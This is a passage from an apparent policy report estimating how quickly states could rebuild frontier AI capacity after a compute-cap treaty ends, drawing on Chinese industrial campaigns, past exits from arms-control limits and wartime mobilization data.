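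Beijing calls such ruinous competition "involution" and has been campaigning against it since 2025. The industry ministry ordered energy inspections at 41 makers of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels. These makers cut their output by about 30 percent over the first ten months of 2025, and prices rose by 39 percent, according to China Policy's *uneven recovery marks China's PV industry 'anti-involution' progress*. But cell and panel makers increased their output by 10 to 13 percent that year. In December the polysilicon makers set up a joint company, with 3 billion yuan in capital, to buy and close surplus plants. Antitrust regulators then halted both the coordinated cuts and the joint company.

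Beijing also ended a 9 percent tax rebate on solar exports on April 1, 2026, as S&P Ratings (China)'s *China's Photovoltaic Industry* (2026) had expected. Panel output finally fell by 35 percent in the first half of that year, according to Caixin Global's *China's New Solar Build-Out Plunges* (2026). New installations in China fell by 66 percent, partly because of the previous year's rush to install. The top solar companies still expected to lose a combined total of more than 10 billion yuan over those six months, according to Xiao's *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (2026).

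Chinese regulators needed only days to stop a few internet companies from buying an Nvidia chip. Closing solar factories took much longer because hundreds of companies and local governments depended on them, and because two parts of the central government wanted different things.

### Masks and hospitals

China made half the world's face masks in 2019, but when Covid-19 broke out its factories were closed for the Lunar New Year. On February 2, 2020, output was just over 10 million masks a day and 60 percent of capacity had restarted, according to Xinhua's *Mask production in China resumes 60% capacity* (2020). Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 110m units* (2020) reports that output reached 116 million a day by February 29. Over the same month, capacity grew from 20 million to 110 million a day.

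Bringing the existing factories back to full production would have doubled output to about 20 million. Nearly all the rest came from new production lines set up by about 3,000 companies. These companies included the carmakers BYD and SAIC and the iPhone assembler Foxconn, according to the South China Morning Post's *China boosts face mask production capacity by 450 per cent*. BYD built its first line in a little over ten days and was soon making 10 million masks a day, Song reports in *EV maker BYD's daily output of face masks reaches 10 million units*.

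Officials approved new producers quickly. They also promised to buy surplus masks for the state's reserves, which removed much of the risk of entering a market that might soon collapse. The industry ministry tracked each supplier's capacity, output and stocks on a national platform and directed deliveries to the areas that needed them most, according to *Experiences and Practices in the Current Prevention and Control*. China also imported more protective equipment and exported less, as the economist Chad Bown, quoted in *Chinese whispers*, points out.

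Requisition was less useful. In early February the city of Dali, in Yunnan province, seized a shipment of masks on its way to Chongqing, which also had an outbreak. The seizure didn't add to the country's supply of masks, and after a public outcry Dali had to give the shipment back. Its officials were disciplined.

The government had more trouble increasing the supply of N95 masks, which filter out finer particles. Daily N95 output rose less than threefold in February, from 600,000 to 1.66 million, while total mask output rose about twelvefold. The filter layer needs a fabric that ordinary textile machines can't make. On February 24 the state oil company Sinopec decided to invest 200 million yuan in its own production lines for the fabric. They were running by March 7, according to Beijing Review (2020). Sinopec already made the plastic that goes into the fabric, and suppliers knew how to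 build the machines.

By April China had more protective equipment than it needed and was sending it abroad, partly to gain influence, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Economics and Trade Bulletin* (2020).

Jensen Huang was probably referring to the Wuhan hospitals when he spoke of China building a hospital in a weekend. The city commissioned the 1,000-bed Huoshenshan Hospital on January 23, 2020, and handed it to the army on February 2. A second hospital, Leishenshan, had 1,396 beds and took 12 days to build, according to *The health and economic impact of constructing temporary field hospitals*.

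Huoshenshan's builders could work from the drawings of a hospital that Beijing had built for the SARS outbreak of 2003, which a state design institute supplied, according to *Strategic management and risk control of emergency hospital construction*. Huoshenshan and Wuhan's other emergency hospital, Leishenshan, consisted largely of standard containers that crews could join on site. The government supplied the land, suspended the usual procedures and called in thousands of workers from state construction companies. Leishenshan closed after 67 days, whereas a large data center has to run for years and uses far more electricity than a hospital. A hospital built in ten days is therefore weak evidence of how quickly China could build a large data center.

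### Advanced chips

Beijing has backed chips at least as firmly as it backed railways. Its Big Fund for chips raised about 690 billion yuan in three rounds between 2014 and 2024. DiPippo and colleagues note that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" on chips and other core technologies.

Some of this money went into projects that failed badly. In November 2017 a district government in Wuhan and a little-known private company founded Hongxin Semiconductor, or HSMC, and planned to invest 128 billion yuan in making advanced chips. Its founders had no experience in the industry, but they hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and bought a printing machine from ASML. The machine arrived in December 2019, and within weeks HSMC had pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The district reported a large funding gap in July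 2020 and later took the company over. HSMC dismissed its staff in early 2021 without having produced a chip.

HSMC ran out of money before it could really try to make chips, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard chipmaking is. But local officials had been unable to tell a serious chip company from a hopeless one. They would have found it much easier to judge a railway viaduct or a container hospital.

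More experienced people got into trouble too. In July 2022 investigators detained Ding Wenwu, who headed the Big Fund, and other executives connected with it. Zhao Weiguo, who had run the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup until it defaulted on its debts, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2025. Corruption can't be the main reason for China's slow progress in chips, though, because the railway ministry was also corrupt and still built its network.

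The larger problem is equipment. ASML's most advanced machines print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let the company sell one to China. In 2023 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, made fairly advanced phone chips for Huawei with older ASML machines, but that method takes more steps and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secretive project in Shenzhen employing former ASML engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine. The prototype could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for one in 2028. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to chips on the market.

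A machine like this depends on thousands of specialized parts and on skills that engineers learn by correcting one another's mistakes over many years. The state can pay for the attempts and bring the engineers together, but it can't speed up the learning much. Chinese companies have done much better with older types of chips, for which they could buy the equipment abroad.

### Does the pattern hold?

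These cases suggest that state direction works quickly when somebody already knows how to make the product and builders can copy it many times, but slowly when the knowledge is missing. With Covid-19 vaccines, Chinese companies used a very old method, inactivated virus, and had a vaccine approved by the end of 2020. China did not authorize a domestic mRNA vaccine until March 2023, more than two years after the first American one.

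High-speed trains are a partial exception, because Chinese companies couldn't build reliable ones in 2004, but they could buy the knowledge from four companies that were eager to sell it. So having the know-how at the start matters less than finding someone who will supply it, and nobody will supply China with the know-how for ASML's best machines.

The atomic bomb is a harder case. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, but China still tested a bomb in October 1964. State command clearly helped to produce knowledge China lacked. But the Soviets had provided years of training and equipment, and the project took almost a decade. It also needed only one device that worked, at any price, whereas a chip factory has to make huge numbers of nearly perfect chips.

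Solar cells are a different kind of exception. China began by copying foreign designs and now holds several of the world efficiency records, including 34.85 percent for a cell that combines silicon with perovskite, a newer material. Chinese industry can therefore create know-how as well as copy it. But it did so over about two decades, through competition among many companies, and a government can't speed up that process much by decree. DeepSeek's models also came from a private company that no ministry had picked to lead the field.

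### What this means for AI

Power lines, substations and data halls have a lot in common with railways, and Chinese crews have built the same kinds of line and substation many times. The railway record suggests that China could work on dozens of AI sites at once if the leadership gave the order, but not that it would finish the first one unusually soon. A new rail line took about three years even at the height of the boom, and a very large grid connection can take at least as long. For a country that wants to train one frontier model as soon as possible, finishing one site matters much more than having many under construction.

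The hospitals are a better model for building a single data center. Officials could choose a site that already has power, use an existing design and install factory-made modules, as Chinese data center builders do. The work would still take months.

Solar power is a good precedent for mass-producing standard equipment if the government tolerates waste. Local governments chasing the same target produced both cheap solar panels and the idle data centers of 2025. Surplus data center halls and electrical equipment could be useful in an emergency, but the companies that built them would have lost money on them for years beforehand.

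Railway finance is harder to copy. A viaduct lasts many decades, so the railway company can spread its debt over a long period, but AI chips are too short-lived for their owner to do the same. The draft 2-trillion-yuan plan for the national computing network would cost about a third of what the railway company owes, but operators would have to replace much of the equipment long before a railway would pay off its loans.

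China's rail build-out is a weaker guide to how fast it could obtain the newest chips than to how fast it could build the rest of an AI cluster. If a treaty had only dispersed China's chips, Beijing would mainly face a construction problem of a kind it has solved many times. If the treaty had destroyed them, China would need new ones, and it could not expect foreign suppliers to help as they did with trains in 2004. An American government that had just fallen out with Beijing would have strong reason to press its allies not to sell China any chips.

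Knowledge of how to train a frontier model falls somewhere in between. China has it now, but if a long treaty broke up the research teams, Beijing would have to bring the researchers back or let new teams learn by trial and error.

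## How fast did states move when they left earlier arms limits?

Three exits from arms limits resemble the collapse of a compute cap more closely than the build-outs described so far, none of which began with a country leaving an arms agreement. They are the end of a pause in nuclear testing in 1961, the end of the naval treaties in 1936, and the American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. In each case, how soon a government acted depended heavily on what it had prepared while the limit still applied.

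### The nuclear test moratorium

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from October 31 while diplomats negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union tested until November 3, and then neither country tested again for almost three years. The pause was voluntary, involved no inspections, and did not prohibit either side from preparing to test.

On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and on September 1 it exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. It set off 45 explosions in 65 days, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a physicist who helped run the American tests. Six days after the first explosion, American intelligence agencies concluded in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) that work at the test sites had been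 under way for many months, and that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July.

President Kennedy authorized underground tests on September 5, and the first took place in Nevada on September 15. The United States could respond within two weeks because crews had kept working on other projects at the Nevada site, including research on nuclear rockets and on detecting underground explosions. They had prepared eight or ten usable test sites in the process, and the weapons laboratories had kept most of their experienced staff.

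Officials had held back from more obvious preparations because they feared the press would notice. By the end of August they had not authorized drilling new vertical shafts or bought the special cable that carries measurements away from a bomb. Suppliers had recently been delivering such cable one to four months late. General Austin Betts, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, told the laboratories that meeting the date of the first test mattered more than what they learned from it.

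The United States resumed atmospheric testing on April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. It had disbanded its organization for overseas tests and largely dismantled its Pacific site, and the commission had convinced itself that nobody would allow atmospheric tests again. Kennedy also hesitated. He didn't order preparations until November 2, and he approved the tests themselves on March 2. By then a new task force was assembling 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships. Ogle, its scientific deputy, told Time that such an operation normally took two years to set up and that his people were doing it in four months.

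The haste showed in the high-altitude tests, which used missiles to carry the bombs. In June 1962 controllers lost reliable tracking of one missile and destroyed its warhead in flight. Another missile broke up that month about a minute after launch. In July a third burned on the launch pad and contaminated it with plutonium. Kennedy had wanted to finish the series within two or three months, but the last Pacific test was in November.

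### Paying to stay ready

In a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy explained why he would not accept another uninspected pause in testing. He argued that a free society can't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen. His administration had studied keeping laboratories on standby and "found it impossible of execution."

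Eighteen months later, Kennedy promised something close to it when he guaranteed to the Senate, in a September 1963 letter, that the United States would stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere (Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*). This was one of four safeguards the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on in return for supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited all nuclear tests except underground ones. The promise was more realistic this time because the laboratories could keep testing underground.

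The Pentagon's share of this readiness program was $88 million in fiscal year 1964, according to the State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965*. That is roughly $900 million in today's money. The Air Force kept bombers and three flying laboratories ready, and every year from 1964 to 1968 a task force rehearsed in the Pacific with dummy bombs. According to Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, 971 people took part in 1967. Between rehearsals, the crews stayed in practice by flying around the world to study solar eclipses and the northern lights.

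At first, officials considered how to resume testing within two or three months of a Soviet exit, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests*. By about 1970, they had ended the rehearsals to save money and were planning on five to six months for even the earliest tests. The program closed in 1975, after President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. The United States paid for readiness during only the first 12 years of the treaty, which is still in force.

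Ogle's editors, who completed his history after his death, concluded that people and equipment stay ready only if they have closely related, useful work to do. They also warned that skills decay unnoticed. When full testing resumed, it revealed faults in several weapons that designers had trusted.

### The naval treaties

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the main navies' warships and stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from starting new battleships until 1937. Japan, which wanted equality with the other two, gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal on December 29, 1934. The limits expired on December 31, 1936.

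Japan's notice also gave its rivals two years to prepare. Britain began assembling the hulls of two battleships on January 1, 1937, the first day it legally could. The Admiralty had already chosen the size of their guns in autumn 1935, because the gun mountings would take longest to make. The United States began assembling the hull of the battleship *North Carolina* on October 27, 1937, and Japan began assembling *Yamato*'s eight days later.

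*Yamato* weighed almost twice the old treaty limit of 35,000 tons and carried the largest guns ever mounted on a battleship. The Japanese navy hid the construction so well that foreign navies didn't learn the true size of the guns until well into the war. Designers started work on the ship in 1934, but it entered service only in December 1941, eight months after the smaller *North Carolina*.

Both countries had designed ships that they could upgrade once the limits ended. Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers carried 6-inch guns, as the London treaty required for their category. Their designers had planned for 8-inch guns, however, and the navy installed these in 1939 and 1940. Japan also built submarine support ships that shipyards could convert into aircraft carriers. The US Navy planned *North Carolina* around 14-inch guns but made sure the ship could take 16-inch ones, and it switched to the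 larger guns in 1937, before construction began.

American industry mattered far more in the longer race. On July 19, 1940, a month after France fell, Roosevelt signed a law to enlarge the navy by about 70 percent, including 18 aircraft carriers. By the time Japan surrendered, the United States had put 17 large carriers of the new *Essex* class into service, while Japan had added only a handful of comparable ships since Pearl Harbor. Japanese naval leaders could see in 1941 that the balance would get worse for Japan every year, and some argued for going to war soon because of this. A country that gains an early lead in AI after a treaty collapses might reason similarly if it expects to be overtaken.

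### The INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having, making or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The Trump administration gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on August 2.

On August 18 the Pentagon launched a formerly banned type of missile from San Nicolas Island, California, and hit a target more than 500 km away, according to DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019). It could do this within 16 days because the missile was a modified Navy Tomahawk, as PBS's *Pentagon conducts test of previously banned missile* (2019) reports. Navy ships already used the launcher, a Mk-41, according to Dahlgren's *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (2019).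 The treaty had never covered ship-launched missiles.

In 2017, Congress had also approved research on a ground-launched version. The research was legal as long as nobody built or flew one. Pentagon officials said in March 2019 that they would test a missile once the treaty had ended, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout*.

The Army took much longer to get a usable weapon. It received its first battery of new launchers for such missiles in late 2022 and first sent one abroad, to the Philippines, in April 2024, more than four and a half years after the test.

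### What the first move depended on

The table counts from September 1, 1961 for the moratorium and otherwise from the day the treaty ended.

| First step after the limit | Date | Days | Ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atmospheric test | September 1, 1961 | 0 | Test sites for a full series |
| American underground test | September 15, 1961 | 14 | Tunnels, shafts and laboratory staff |
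| American atmospheric test | April 25, 1962 | 236 | Laboratory staff, but no overseas task force |
| British battleships | January 1, 1937 | 1 | Designs, guns and shipyard orders |
| American battleship | October 27, 1937 | 300 | Design and funding |
| Japanese battleship | November 4, 1937 | 308 | Design |
| American missile test | August 18, 2019 | 16 | Missile, launcher and research |

The two American nuclear tests are the most useful comparison because they took place under the same president and laws and relied on the same laboratories. The underground test took 14 days and the atmospheric test took 236. Kennedy's reluctance to cause fallout explains part of the gap, but the atmospheric test still took almost six months after he ordered preparations, about 12 times as long as the whole underground response.

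A state's first move often didn't predict what followed. The laboratories learned little from the Nevada test of September 15, and a single Tomahawk launch didn't give the Army a missile force. A first frontier model would be more useful than a demonstration, because its developer could use it to help build the next one. But a country that could add chips and power faster might still overtake the one that moved first, as American shipyards overtook Japan's.

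### Preparing under a compute cap

A compute cap would still let both governments do a lot to prepare to leave it. Large data centers running permitted models would keep their power, cooling and operators ready, much as the Nevada site did. An owner could also design a hall with space for the fast cables that training needs, without installing them, following the example of the *Mogami* cruisers.

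Standby contracts would be cheap. A government could pay builders and equipment makers a yearly fee to be ready to start work the day the treaty ended. It could also stockpile transformers and other equipment that takes a long time to make. Buying enough cable in 1960 would have spared the Nevada laboratories much of their trouble.

Staff would be harder to retain. Researchers could keep working on the safety and everyday use of existing models, but the draft treaty described at the start would ban training research, the work most closely related to building a new frontier model. They would be worse off than the weapons designers, who could still test underground after 1963. A team that spent ten years maintaining old models might be no readier than the eclipse-watching crews would have been without their annual rehearsals.

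Money would hardly be an obstacle at today's level of AI spending. Keeping Congress interested would be harder, since even a nuclear readiness program backed by the Joint Chiefs lost its funding before the Cold War ended.

Each side's preparations would also shorten its breakout time, so the other side would want to know about them. Foreign newspapers reported the American rehearsals of the 1960s, and the Soviet Union stayed in the test ban anyway. Open preparation might alarm a rival less than a secret program it discovers later.

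A closed political system can probably hide preparation better than an open one. The Soviet test series and *Yamato* support this. John Foster, the former Pentagon research chief, wrote in his foreword to Ogle's history that the United States was "severely self-constrained" in preparing secretly. In China, officials could give the state grid company and a few AI firms standby instructions by telephone, while an American program would leave traces in budgets, company filings and the press. The advantage is much smaller for large sites, because satellites and electricity use would reveal a new gigawatt data center in either country. A few hundred researchers could work on training methods unnoticed in an ordinary office building.

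### Would China cheat while American law bound Washington?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China supports AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. They write that American courts and agencies would make companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They see the same pattern in Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet arms control. They also consider effective verification of an AI agreement impossible, and think the United States should restrict China's access to chips and equipment instead.

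Their best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, though it involves a treaty violation rather than one of the three exits. After signing the 1972 convention against biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly built a program to make them that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had already given up its own program and destroyed its stocks. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. But the convention had no provision for inspections, which the draft AI treaty depends on.

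Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles are a weaker precedent for a claim about closed systems, because Germany was a democracy during much of the cheating. Its army ran a secret flying school in the Soviet Union from 1925. The free press did expose illegal military aviation, in a magazine edited by Carl von Ossietzky, but a German court convicted him of treason and espionage, and the government continued the violations.

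During the test moratorium, American officials found no convincing evidence that the Soviets had tested secretly before September 1961. The Soviets deceived the United States about their preparations to test, but no rule prohibited those preparations. American law allowed Washington to prepare too, but officials held back because they feared publicity and hoped the talks would succeed. Congress would probably have paid for more preparation if Kennedy had asked.

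Japan gave notice that it was leaving, as the treaty required, and waited until the limits had expired before laying down its giant battleship, but it also built cruisers heavier than it declared. The United States, meanwhile, had spent years below the limits because of public opinion and because Congress wouldn't pay for all the ships that the treaties allowed, and changing the treaties would not have removed either constraint.

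The INF Treaty fits the argument better. If the American accusation was right, Russia developed and deployed a banned missile while the United States kept to the treaty for five more years. But American law made withdrawal easy. The president withdrew on six months' notice without a vote in Congress, and the Pentagon had a missile to test almost immediately.

The law would bind American companies more tightly than it bound the president in 2019, since they could be prosecuted for an illegal training run until Congress or the courts released them. Chinese companies would be just as constrained if their government wanted them to be, as its orders to stop buying Nvidia chips showed. The risk of unequal compliance therefore comes mostly from what Beijing might secretly permit. That risk is serious for research into training methods, which inspectors could hardly see, and much smaller for a cluster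 of 100,000 chips.

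## Do authoritarian states adopt and mobilize technology faster than democracies?

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union shifted a larger share of its economy to military use within two years than any other great power, and in 1957 it put the first satellite into orbit. Yet when it collapsed in 1991, most families there still had no telephone. People who argue about whether authoritarian states are faster with technology often treat three abilities as one: inventing something, spreading it through an economy, and concentrating resources on one goal. A country can be good at one and bad at another. Training a new frontier model after a treaty collapsed would depend mostly on concentrating resources.

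### Inventing

Economists have usually expected dictatorships to invent little, because investors fear that the state will take what they build and rulers fear that new technology will weaken them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China, a technology that rulers have good reason to like.

"AI-tocracy" matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts and with the software that 7,837 Chinese companies registered. After unrest in an area, its police bought more facial recognition, mostly in the following quarter. Economic growth might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the paper also used local weather to predict unrest, and found similar results. Weather that normally led to unrest led to less of it in areas that had already bought more of the technology.

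The contracts also helped the suppliers. Two years after its first police contract in a period of high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent. Many of these were for commercial customers, and the company was about three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts from other public bodies in the same areas, such as hospitals and schools, had a smaller effect. One likely reason is that police contracts gave companies access to data they could use in other products.

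This is good evidence that an authoritarian government can speed up a private industry by buying its products. It is weaker evidence that authoritarianism itself helps, because the study doesn't include a democracy for comparison, and Beraja and colleagues mention that Pentagon research led to the internet in much the same way. They also describe the new products as mostly small inventions.

Rivalry with other countries may matter more than the type of government. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* cites the political scientist Mark Taylor, who argues that governments support invention when they fear foreign threats more than trouble at home. Evidence from wartime weapons fits his argument fairly well. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, finds no strong link between a country's wealth and the quality of its weapons, and notes that the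 Germans met superior Soviet tanks in 1941.

### Spreading a technology through an economy

New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after rich ones than they did in the nineteenth century. But the gap in how intensively countries use them has grown, according to Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*

Politics can cause part of such a gap. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, followed 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over more than two centuries. They reasoned that a canal company would pay politicians to obstruct railways if that would keep canals competitive, but that nobody would pay to protect a product that could not compete even with such help. A politician will accept the payment only if it is worth the trouble of passing the rule and the risk of losing office, and elections and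 independent courts increase both. So if lobbying matters, democracy should make the most difference for new technologies that compete with an established one.

Historical research has found that technologies with an established competitor spread more slowly under military and less democratic governments. Examples include railways in nineteenth-century China and telephones in Japan under the military government of 1932–1945. In related work, Comin and Hobijn found that education, openness to trade and experience with earlier technologies also had a large influence on the speed of adoption. An authoritarian government may have fewer people to persuade when it wants to adopt a technology, but this also makes it easier for a favored industry to get a competing technology blocked.

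Milner and Solstad extended the data to nearly 160 countries and the years 1820 to 2008. In their model, a government chooses its level of support for a new technology, *s*, to maximize

*3V(s; τ) + f(s) + c(s)*

*V* is the expected result of a clash with another country. It counts three times because the government, established firms and consumers would all suffer from a defeat. As support rises, *f* falls because established firms lose from the new technology, and *c* rises because consumers gain from it. *τ* measures international competition, which is stronger when disputes are likely and countries are closely matched. As *τ* rises, better technology becomes more valuable for defense, and the government becomes more willing to override the established firms.

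The historical data fit the model. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated in a few countries, the adoption rate rose from about 4.3 to 5.6 percent a year. Democracy had a smaller positive effect. Judging by the rounded coefficient, a shift of one standard deviation toward democracy added roughly 0.7 percentage points. But the whole model explains less than a tenth of the yearly variation in adoption. The model also concerns periods when many countries hurry at once, so it suggests that the collapse of a treaty would spur both governments to act, but does not show which would act faster.

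The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the leading power in an industrial revolution is the country that spreads new technology most widely. He told the Sinica Podcast that this matters more than having the most brilliant Silicon Valley. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and used machine tools more widely. On this view, broad technical education and links between universities and ordinary firms matter more than a central plan. The book identifies a "diffusion deficit" in China, though the host of Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* suggests that open-source AI may be closing it.

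The Chinese state can also help a technology spread. Yang and Zhang describe it bringing together more than 120 companies, universities and industry groups to write common standards for humanoid robots. But Ding's argument covers decades, and a country could lose the long contest he describes and still be first to train one model.

### Who uses AI more?

The available figures don't clearly show which country has adopted AI more widely. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. That was about 43 percent of the population. In the United States, an August 2025 survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 55 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used it. The Chinese percentage includes children and the elderly, so working-age people may use AI at about the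 same rate in both countries.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives a very different picture. It estimates that 28 percent of working-age Americans and 16 percent of working-age Chinese used AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft relies partly on data from its own products, which probably miss much of what people do on Chinese apps. The Chinese government has a reason to count generously, because in August 2025 it set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027.

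In Microsoft's ranking, the United Arab Emirates came first with 64 percent and Singapore second with 61 percent. Neither is a liberal democracy, but both are small and rich, with governments that promote AI. Norway, a democracy with similar advantages, was third.

Wide use of AI would help a country rebuild mainly by providing revenue and trained engineers. It would also create customers who object when a company diverts their chips to a training run. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts 15 Chinese organizations and four American ones that have, since the start of 2025, released the weights of an original model with at least 250 billion parameters. The count leaves out the best American models, whose weights are private, but it suggests that several Chinese teams could take part in a rebuild.

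### Mobilizing for one goal

The best evidence on mobilization comes from the Second World War, when governments of every type tried to mobilize at about the same time. The table shows military spending as a percentage of national output (Harrison 2019, in *World War II*) and the largest rise over two years (Harrison's 1998 chapter). The Soviet figures are in constant prices and the others are in current prices.

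| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Largest two-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 | 44 points |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 | 43 points |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 38 points |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 | 31 points |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – | 29 points |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – | 15 points |

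In the last column, the Soviet Union shifted the most and Fascist Italy the least, and both were dictatorships. Japan's big rise came only in 1942–1944, when it was already losing the war, and its economy then collapsed. Britain started behind Germany but overtook it within a year.

A smaller share of a bigger economy can also buy more weapons. American output nearly doubled from 1938 to 1944, so 42 percent of it paid for far more than 76 percent of Japan's.

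*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) found that, across 20 cases from the two world wars, a country's prewar income per person accounted for three-fifths of the variation in how well its total output held up. Poor countries needed most of their workers on farms and lacked the railways and officials to direct the resources they had.

The Soviet Union was much poorer than Germany but shifted spending to the war several times faster than its income would predict. Harrison attributes this to its command system. Income, distance from the fighting and the command system together explain more than four-fifths of the variation in how quickly 14 countries shifted their spending. But the Soviet Union was the only command economy among them, so the calculation can't separate the effect of command from anything else unusual about the country.

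The Soviet Union was also unusual because Germany had invaded it, it received Allied aid, and it had prepared for years. Harrison notes that Stalin secretly sped up rearmament during the Geneva disarmament talks of 1932–1934. The invasion also shrank the economy, which raises the military share of output. If output falls by a quarter and military spending stays the same, a share of 28 percent becomes 37. That would account for 9 of the 33 percentage points by which the Soviet share rose in 1942. Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov, in *That is why Mark Harrison is "right and wrong"*, likewise stress wartime losses of output and think that political systems mattered less than economic circumstances.

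Detailed planning seems to have mattered less than the planners' reputation suggests. The Soviet economy was most heavily mobilized while its administration was in chaos, and central planners took proper control only after the war had turned in the Soviet Union's favor. Japan's economy was highly centralized but still ran out of imported fuel and materials. Harrison concludes that a country's ability to keep food, fuel and parts moving under stress mattered more than detailed controls.

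He argues that in twentieth-century wars it helped to have either a wealthy market economy or totalitarian control with no concern for the harm to people, and that "nothing in between made much difference." China today is somewhere in between, but it isn't a country of poor farmers whose cities would starve if it mobilized. An AI rebuild would also need a much smaller share of the economy than a world war. The roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026 is a little over 2 percent of American output.

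### Where command saves time

In political science, a veto player is a person or body that must agree before a decision can be made. Suppose each veto player has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a project within a month. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree in time is 35 percent with ten veto players and 73 percent with three.

China's leadership can often reduce the number of separate consents a project needs because the state owns urban land, local governments can take farmland for development, and state banks provide most of the credit. This saves time mainly on decisions and permits.

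### False reports and slow corrections

A government that commands an economy depends on reports from the people it commands, who have an incentive to send good news. The worst case is China's Great Leap Forward. In 1958 local officials competed to announce record harvests, and the government claimed 375 million tons of grain. The official figure is now about 200 million tons. The state took its share of the grain based on the false reports, which left villages with too little to eat. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

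When Defense Minister Peng Dehuai criticized the Great Leap Forward in July 1959, Mao Zedong removed him and officials pushed the campaign even harder. The famine lasted until 1961. China has changed greatly since then, but its leaders are still slow to abandon policies they have tied to their own authority. Beijing kept its zero-Covid lockdowns until December 2022, then dropped them within weeks of large protests, before enough elderly people had received booster shots.

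Exaggeration is common in less extreme conditions too. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that authoritarian governments overstate annual growth by about a third.

In an AI rebuild, a provincial official could report a cluster as finished when the chips were in their racks but the network kept failing. The official's superiors would find out only when engineers tried to train a model on it. The final model's performance would be harder to fake, because the leadership could have several teams test it. State command should therefore work better for one frontier model than for a harvest spread over thousands of counties, provided the leadership also checks the intermediate steps.

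Campaigns also tend to overshoot because officials who chase a target have little reason to stop, as with the idle Chinese data centers of 2023–2025. Democracies overshoot too. In March 1942, American officers warned that the country would have "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns" because it was starting too many projects at once. Harrison compares this with Germany in 1917, where new factories stood unfinished or idle for lack of coal and workers. The waste mattered little in the United States because the country was rich, but it helped bring down Germany's war economy.

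Democracies may be better at noticing such mistakes. Senators investigated the delays at Ford's bomber plant during the war, and newspapers reported what they found. Publicity doesn't guarantee a quick solution, though. PJM's overloaded grid queue was publicly known, and it still took four years to clear.

### Vetoes, lawsuits and elections

The American system gives opponents several chances to stop a project. A county can refuse to rezone land, a neighbor can sue, and Congress can withhold money. Even a policy that survives these challenges can end after an election, as President Biden's reporting rules for large AI models did.

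But democracies can suspend many of these vetoes when they are frightened enough. On May 22, 1940, as German armies advanced through France, the British Parliament took a single day to pass a law that let the government direct any person and take control of any property. Britain then ran one of the most controlled economies of the war while keeping its parliament. The U.S. Congress also moved fast on pandemic relief in 2020. Both countries acted quickly because almost everyone agreed the danger was real, and there may be no such agreement when a treaty collapses.

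Lawsuits are also less of an obstacle than one might expect from their number, because a judge doesn't have to stop a project while a case continues. A rebuild that took a year might be over before the next election. Authoritarian governments change leaders less often, but a new leader may not keep the old priorities.

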